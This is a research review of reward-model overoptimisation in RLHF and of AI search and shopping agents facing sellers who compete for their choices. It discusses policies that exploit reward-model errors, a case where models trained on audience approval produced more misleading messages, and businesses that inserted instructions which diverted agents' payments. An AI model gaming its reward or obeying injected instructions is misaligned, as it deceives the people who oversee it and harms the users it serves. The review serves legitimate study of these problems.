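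Ridge works in this example because zero is a low enough score to keep odd answers from beating good ones. If the scores were posterior means under a correct prior, the answer with the highest score would also have the highest expected value, and a larger n would never hurt on average.

### Pessimism and ensembles

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how general this problem is. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error across the starting model's answers, and let C measure how rare the best answers are. In the example C is 5, since one answer in five is good. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the loss from best-of-n is

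C/n + √(n × ε²)

The C/n term falls as the system draws more answers, but the other term grows without limit. The loss does grow this way in some constructed cases, so the bound isn't just too cautious.

Their alternative draws answers at random and accepts each with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds a cutoff. This makes a rare answer with a very high score less likely to win automatically. A parameter β controls how cautious the rule is, and the loss is at most about

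√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

The term β × C is the bias from being too cautious, and ε²/β is the loss from overoptimisation. The best β is ε/√C, so β should be larger when the reward model is less accurate. Once n is large enough, raising it further doesn't weaken this guarantee. The formula resembles the bias-variance tradeoff for λ, but β constrains the choice of answers without changing the reward model.

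Huang and colleagues tested both rules on school mathematics problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 answers per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. The comparison favours the pessimistic rule, because they tuned its β but kept n at its maximum for best-of-n. Many of the differences across their tests also weren't statistically significant.

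Another approach is to fit several reward models and lower the scores of answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation. Suppose the example above used three reward models, each fitted to separate ratings, and ranked answers by the lowest of the three scores. An odd answer would then score high only if all three of its ratings were lucky, which happens one time in eight. The average true value would rise from 0.21 to 0.76 at n = 100, but would still be −0.43 at n = 1,000.

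Disagreement among reward models reveals variance but not an error they all share. If all the raters like long answers, all three reward models will give long answers higher scores. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) searches for disagreement by training two small language models in a leader-follower game whose payoff is the variance among five preference models. This can uncover answers on which the ensemble is unreliable, but not ones that all five models get wrong in the same way.

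### Reward models that can't represent the truth

Overoptimisation can occur without any noise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The score is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

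Suppose only the rare answer has that feature, with a value of 1. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Average acceptability starts at 0.74, rises to 0.82 when β is about 0.09, then falls to 0.47 at β = 0.02, where the policy gives the rare answer most of the time. The score looked useful across the starting answers because it ranked the two common ones correctly.

If the reward model can't separate the spurious feature from quality, neither a lower λ nor more ratings will fix this, but a more flexible reward model might. Greater flexibility also reduces bias, and it has better experimental support than lowering λ does. When Wolf and colleagues replaced 70-million-parameter reward models with 160-million-parameter ones, the policies' true scores improved consistently.

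### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty limits how much probability the policy can move, but doesn't always limit how much of the score comes from error. Suppose each score is the true value plus an independent error, and the chance of an error above t is 1/t² for any t above 1. Then one answer in a million has an error above 1,000.

A policy could draw 1% of its answers from that group and the rest as before. The KL divergence would be at most 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14, yet the average score would rise by roughly 10 or more with no change in true value. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by only about 0.5.

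Users may not notice much harm, because 99% of the answers are the same as before. But the training has achieved nothing, even though the score makes it look like a great success. Capping the scores would help. Shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't, because the extreme errors stay just as large relative to everything else.

### Ratings of the policy's own answers

Developers often repeat the procedure, collecting new ratings on the policy's answers and refitting the reward model. This should correct the kind of error in the best-of-n example. At n = 1,000, over 99% of the returned answers are odd ones with lucky ratings, so raters would soon find that they are bad. Repeating the procedure wouldn't correct a preference for length that all the raters share.

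Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of this process. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of people. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

After one round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive, but a little overoptimisation remained. Most methods improved little after the third round. Pooling the ratings from all rounds worked best, though part of that benefit may come from having up to four times as much data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one.

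Restarting each round from the original model was safest. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

Refitting a reward model can also go wrong. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the policy as a Stackelberg leader and the reward model as a follower that refits to the policy's answers. Ordinary training ignores how the policy's current answers will affect the next reward model, much as a lender who keeps refitting ignores how its rule affects borrowers. In their small simulations, the policy was especially likely to settle on bad answers when the reward model was too simple to represent true value.

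The method adds a correction to the score. An answer that currently scores above its true value loses points, because retraining would lower its score. The exact correction also favours answers whose ratings would raise the reward model's scores in general, which isn't necessarily good for users. The practical version includes only the effect of each answer's rating on that answer's own score.

They tested it on a language model with a billion parameters, and another AI model judged the results on 817 questions. A version that calculated the correction from the true preferences won 440 comparisons against ordinary training and lost 256. This is a generous test, since developers don't normally have the true preferences when choosing answers. A version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won only 242 and lost 201, with 374 ties.

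*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset makes reasoning models exploit the reward more when they later train on their own answers.

### One policy in place of rival creators

Creators copy the platform's estimate because a closer match earns them more, whereas developers train a policy to move toward the reward model's estimate. The formula for the true gain therefore applies even to a single policy with no competitors.

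Competition between models does matter when raters disagree, because several models competing for approval might divide the raters between them. Suppose 90 raters care only about one feature of an answer and 10 care only about another, and the starting answers vary equally on both. A reward model fitted to the raters' average preferences gives the features weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With a fixed KL budget, a single policy trained on this reward gives the majority 99% of its largest possible gain and the minority 11%. In the earlier example with 90 trend users and 10 niche users, raising λ drove away the one creator who served the niche users. With a single policy there is no such creator to drive away, and λ has no effect when the starting answers vary equally on both features.

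Papers that describe feedback training as a Stackelberg game often use a different setup from the creator model. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), one well-known version makes the policy the leader and the reward model the follower, as Gauthier and colleagues do. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players are policies, and the follower sees the leader's answer and tries to improve on it. The creator model reverses the first arrangement, so the designer of the reward model commits to λ before the policy responds.

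### Experiments that restrain the policy

There is good evidence that limiting how far the policy moves can prevent overoptimisation. *ROCM* (2025) varies the strength of this limit, β, when training an image generator. At high values of β, the reward model's predictions nearly match what people prefer. As β falls, the predictions rise faster than actual preference. At β = 0.0001, human preference peaks and then declines, and the images become noisy while their scores keep rising.

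*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests periodically resetting the reference point for the KL penalty to the current policy. This worked better than lowering the penalty's weight, β, over time. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near answers on which the reward model has proved reliable.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the right amount of optimisation depends on the data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each smaller model, they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true score.

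With the smallest reward model and noiseless comparisons, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the comparisons were noisy. The data therefore support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. The researchers located each peak using the true score, which developers usually can't see. The theory suggests letting the KL budget grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

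### Experiments that regularise the reward model

There is much less evidence on λ itself. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits reward models with λ at 0, 0.1 and 1. Without a penalty, the scores keep growing during training. With a penalty, preferred answers settle at scores between about 0 and 2, and rejected ones between about −1 and −2. These results concern the stability of the scores, not the quality of a policy trained on them.

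*BaseReward* (2025) tries weights from 0 to 0.1 on a penalty that pulls scores toward zero, and leaves the penalty out of its final recipe. This also tests the reward model alone. Gauthier and colleagues include a penalty on the reward model's parameters in their theory, but hold it fixed in the simulation where they know the true values.

None of these studies varies λ and then measures true quality after optimisation, and no published experiment appears to do so. It is therefore an open question whether weaker regularisation of the reward model gives better policies.

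Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be slow even with an accurate reward model, if the model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. They call the spread of these scores "reward variance", which is different from the variance of an estimator.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores. Training against it improved true quality more slowly than training against models that ranked only about 60% to 65% of the policy's own pairs correctly but spread their scores more widely. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.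 These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to have a low spread. With longer training, the less accurate models stopped helping sooner, and true quality sometimes fell.

A high penalty λ can reduce the spread of scores and so slow training. If it shrinks all the scores by the same factor, developers can undo the effect by rescaling them, as Razin and colleagues did before comparing their reward models. But if the penalty shrinks the effect of some features more than others, rescaling can't correct the imbalance.

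A direct test would fit reward models to the same ratings with several values of λ, train a policy against each, and compare true quality at the same KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues' setup already has most of what this test needs. Comparing the policies at the same β would mix up two effects, because a higher λ shrinks the scores and so keeps the policy closer to its starting point. A high λ could then seem to prevent overoptimisation when a higher β would have worked just as well.

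## AI systems that read or produce competing content

The policy in the previous section had no rivals. When language models act as search engines or shopping agents, however, sellers can compete by rewriting their pages to be ranked higher or recommended more often. Companies can also train models to compete for customers or voters.

Most experiments on this competition bear only indirectly on the bias-variance tradeoff. Researchers need to know the true value to measure an estimator's bias, and they have to refit the estimator on new samples to measure its variance. Instead, they usually take a trained model and record how its choices change when the text changes.

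### Rewriting a page for an AI search engine

An AI search engine retrieves pages and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewriting a page moves its citation nearer the top. They used about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering product recommendations and general questions. The rewrites were honest changes, such as polishing the prose or adding a summary for the model to read first.

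With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, rewriting produced a statistically significant gain in only 3 of 54 cases. The best method, adding a summary, moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average. It raised 26% of them, lowered 13% and left 61% unchanged. Placing a product first among the documents the model reads moved it up by 2.77 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the reader, no method helped significantly, and every method lowered the average position of retail products.

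Even the small gains shrank as more sellers rewrote their pages, and they approached zero when all of them did. This is almost inevitable, because one page can move up in the ranking only if another moves down. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) instead measures how much of the answer is devoted to a page, giving more weight to the early part. When 80% of pages were rewritten, those that used a single rewriting strategy were less visible than when no pages were rewritten. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) concludes that tests with one seller can't predict what happens when many sellers adopt the same method.

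A ranking also doesn't measure whether users are better off. If every seller rewrites their pages and the order stays the same, the pages may still have become clearer or more misleading. The survey describes one model in which citations and payments together give creators enough reason to keep producing content, so the competition isn't necessarily all wasted effort.

These studies do not measure the bias or variance of an estimator. Puerto and colleagues report "high variance", meaning that changes in rank differ widely from page to page.

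Sellers who rewrite descriptions also differ from the creators in Wang and colleagues' model, who change the video itself on a platform that knows exactly what is in it. These sellers change the evidence about a product without changing the product. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) notes that the platform then has to work out whether a rewrite reflects better quality or manipulation. This is closer to the problem of a lender whose applicants inflate their scores, so it isn't evidence for a lower λ.

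### Shopping agents

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects in a mock online shop with eight products in each category. An AI model made 200 purchases per category, a second AI rewrote one product's description, and the first model then made 200 more. The second AI was told not to invent features.

On average, a product whose listing was rewritten gained 2.7 percentage points of market share when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Market share didn't change significantly in three quarters of the combinations of product category and buyer, but one product gained 23.6 points. Only one seller rewrote its listing at a time, so the gains might shrink if competitors rewrote theirs too.

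The researchers also shuffled the products' positions on the page, which comes closer to measuring bias because position was unrelated to quality. All three models favoured the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise it by about 17%. Telling the models to ignore position didn't reduce the effect much.

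However, a consistent error in one finished model may be variance rather than bias in the statistical sense. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. If another round of training can reverse an error, at least part of it is variance. Separating the two would require training the same kind of model many times.

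The agents also responded strongly to ratings. For a product they bought 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raised that rate to between 15% and 20%. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a rule that responds more strongly to data gives people more reason to inflate it, so agents this sensitive would make fake reviews more profitable.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures a seller's influence in money by finding the price difference at which an agent stops preferring the product with the more persuasive text. This shows more clearly what the influence could cost a user than a change in market share does. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) studies the same kind of influence on agents that choose between software tools whose providers write the descriptions.

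### What customers get

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured customers' benefit directly. In its simulated markets, AI agents represented both the customers and the restaurants or building contractors they bought from. A restaurant customer might want certain dishes and outdoor seating. An order that met the whole request was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order was worth nothing. The customer's benefit was this value minus the price paid.

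When the market gave each buying agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, especially when the search returned more results. In the restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 lowered customers' benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

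Most agents contacted only a few businesses, even when a longer list could have helped them find better deals. They also accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. This does no harm if all the proposals are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that it does when the list is long, because an early proposal is then more likely to come from a business that doesn't suit the customer.

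Some businesses in the tests also made false claims about themselves or their rivals, or inserted instructions aimed at the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and inserted instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. These tests count payments to the manipulator, so they don't show how much customers lost.

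The preference for first proposals is a systematic error, and the figures for customers' benefit reflect all kinds of error together. Neither result separates an estimator's bias from its variance. All the models in these shopping experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Applicants who ask a language model for advice

Models of strategic behaviour usually assume that people know how to respond to a rule, but in the Kenyan experiment, people who couldn't see the formula mostly changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. A language model might give them better advice.

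*How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) tested this with 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings. In the theoretical version, people know the decision rule and choose the effort that maximises their score minus the cost of effort. In the other versions, they follow advice from a language model that hasn't seen the rule. The table shows how much their scores rose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

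| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The advice worked fairly well except in loan approval. There, the theoretical applicants put most of their effort into taking out more property loans, which the rule happened to reward. GPT-5 sensibly advised applicants to reduce their debts and earn more, but this hardly raised their scores. Theory may therefore overstate how much people game a hidden rule that rewards unexpected behavior.

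Advice that leads to a score above the theoretical one isn't necessarily better. The theoretical applicants stop when more effort isn't worthwhile, but a language model's advice may be to keep going.

In these settings, all the theoretical applicants make the same change, so a lender could subtract it. The language models gave different people different advice, which would be harder to correct for unless the lender could predict the advice from an applicant's record. The "variance" that Xie and colleagues report is how unevenly people spread their effort across features. They do not measure the bias or variance of the lender's estimates.

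### Models trained to win an audience

Sellers can train a model on what customers choose, as well as ask it to rewrite a page. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, in simulations of sales, elections and social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred. They then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the comments that the simulated people made.

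The table gives results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points. Another AI model judged which messages were false or misleading.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Misleading or false before | Misleading or false after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
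| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows. The largest increase, 189% for Qwen on social media, amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's social media posts became more accurate even though they became more popular.

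The paper's abstract overstates some of the tradeoffs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. In the version with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

The gains carried over to human participants, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did.

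It is less clear that competition caused the harm. During training, each of the model's messages competed only with another message from the same model, and no rival adapted to it. This resembles the overoptimisation of a single policy more than an equilibrium between sellers. The trained model was also compared only with the untrained one, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself rather than from the audience's preferences.

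El and Zou's results suggest that the audience's approval is a distorted guide to honesty, though the study doesn't measure estimator bias or variance. Weaker regularisation wouldn't correct this error, just as it wouldn't correct raters' shared taste for long answers.

### Conditions under which competition helps

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, several AI providers know something useful to a user but have goals of their own. Each provider commits to a rule for how its AI model will converse, and the user then makes the best use of the AI models. The providers are therefore Stackelberg leaders toward the user, and they play a Nash equilibrium among themselves.

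Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the true state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of provider i. The main condition is that some weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In other words, a weighted average of the providers' goals has to come within ε of the user's goal, apart from a constant. No single provider has to be close.

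If the user tries out all the models and then relies on the best one, this condition guarantees that in every Nash equilibrium the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would provide, minus 2ε. If the user consults all the models together, the same guarantee requires a second condition. When one provider switches to the conversation rule that is best for the user, the probabilities of the resulting actions and states must not depend on which provider switches. This second condition holds if the rule would teach the user the best action, because the user then takes that action whoever recommends it. Another theorem covers users who choose somewhat randomly, but its guarantee includes extra error terms.

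### Two drug makers

Collina and colleagues illustrate the idea with medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, for example, that drug A is right for 60% of patients and drug B for the other 40%. The models can identify the right drug for each patient, but the doctor can't. The doctor gets a payoff of 1 for prescribing the right drug. Each drug's maker also gets 1 when the patient receives the right drug, plus 2 when the doctor prescribes the maker's own drug.

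| Advice the doctor follows | Maker of A | Maker of B | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always the right drug | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1 |

If only the maker of A offers a model, that model always recommends A. Because A is the better guess, the doctor follows this advice and is right 60% of the time. Once both makers offer models, the maker of B can raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1.8 by giving accurate advice, and the doctor will switch to its model.

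The condition holds exactly here, because the average of the two makers' payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 1. If the doctor is right with probability q, the makers' payoffs add up to 2q + 2. They add up to 4 when the advice is perfect, so whenever q is below 1, at least one maker would gain by offering perfect advice. Only perfect advice can be an equilibrium. (The paper scales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which changes the weights but not this conclusion.)

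Now suppose 60% of patients need a drug, 40% need none, and both providers get 2 whenever the doctor prescribes anything. If both models always recommend a drug, each provider gets 2.6. Accurate advice would give each 2.2, so neither switches, and the doctor is right only 60% of the time. Competition doesn't help because no set of weights can cancel a preference that both providers share.

Sellers who care only about making a sale also fail the condition. Suppose two of them each get 1 if the buyer chooses their product, and the buyer gets 1 for choosing the better product and 0 otherwise. A seller's payoff is then the same whether its product is better or worse, so no weighted average of the sellers' payoffs can track the buyer's payoff. The smallest possible ε is ½, which reduces the guarantee to zero. The drug makers meet the condition because they also care whether the patient gets the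 right drug.

The simulated sellers in *Moloch's Bargain* are in this position, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Another difference is that the doctor knows how accurate each model is before choosing one, whereas the simulated customers see only the sales pitches. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't mention silicone, and a customer reading the pitch couldn't have checked this.

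Real users fall somewhere in between. A doctor who tried each model on ten patients and later learned the right answers would almost certainly notice one that was right only 60% of the time. But a model that was right 95% of the time would get all ten right in about 60% of such trials, so a provider could probably favour its own drug occasionally without losing the doctor as a customer.

### Errors that differ and errors that providers share

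Collina and colleagues also explain how the main condition might arise by accident. If every developer aims for the user's goal, and the models' errors are independent and each average to zero, then the average of enough models will be close to that goal. With 10 possible actions and 10 states, their formula requires 415 models to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough in practice, but no market has close to 415 independent developers.

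This argument does depend on the difference between bias and variance, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between developers, as it did for buyers who combined several firms' predictions. A market with many providers can therefore tolerate variance in their goals better than bias. This resembles the lower-bias result, though nobody in this model chooses a λ.

Competition may also make the providers more alike. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes work by Raghavan in which competing generative models tend toward similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this. If the models also come to share errors, adding another model helps less.

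Collina and colleagues tested the main condition by giving a language model 100 rewordings of the same prompt and treating each as a separate provider. The best weighted combination had about half the squared error of the best single version on ethical judgements, and about a quarter on film ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single version on film ratings, so the improvement there depended on the weights. The experiment measures total error without splitting it into bias and variance. It also checks only average error, while the theorem limits the error for every action and state. The 100 rewordings may not differ from one another in the same ways as rival companies' products.

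They also simulated the game in which the user picks one model, with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second provider usually brought a significant improvement.
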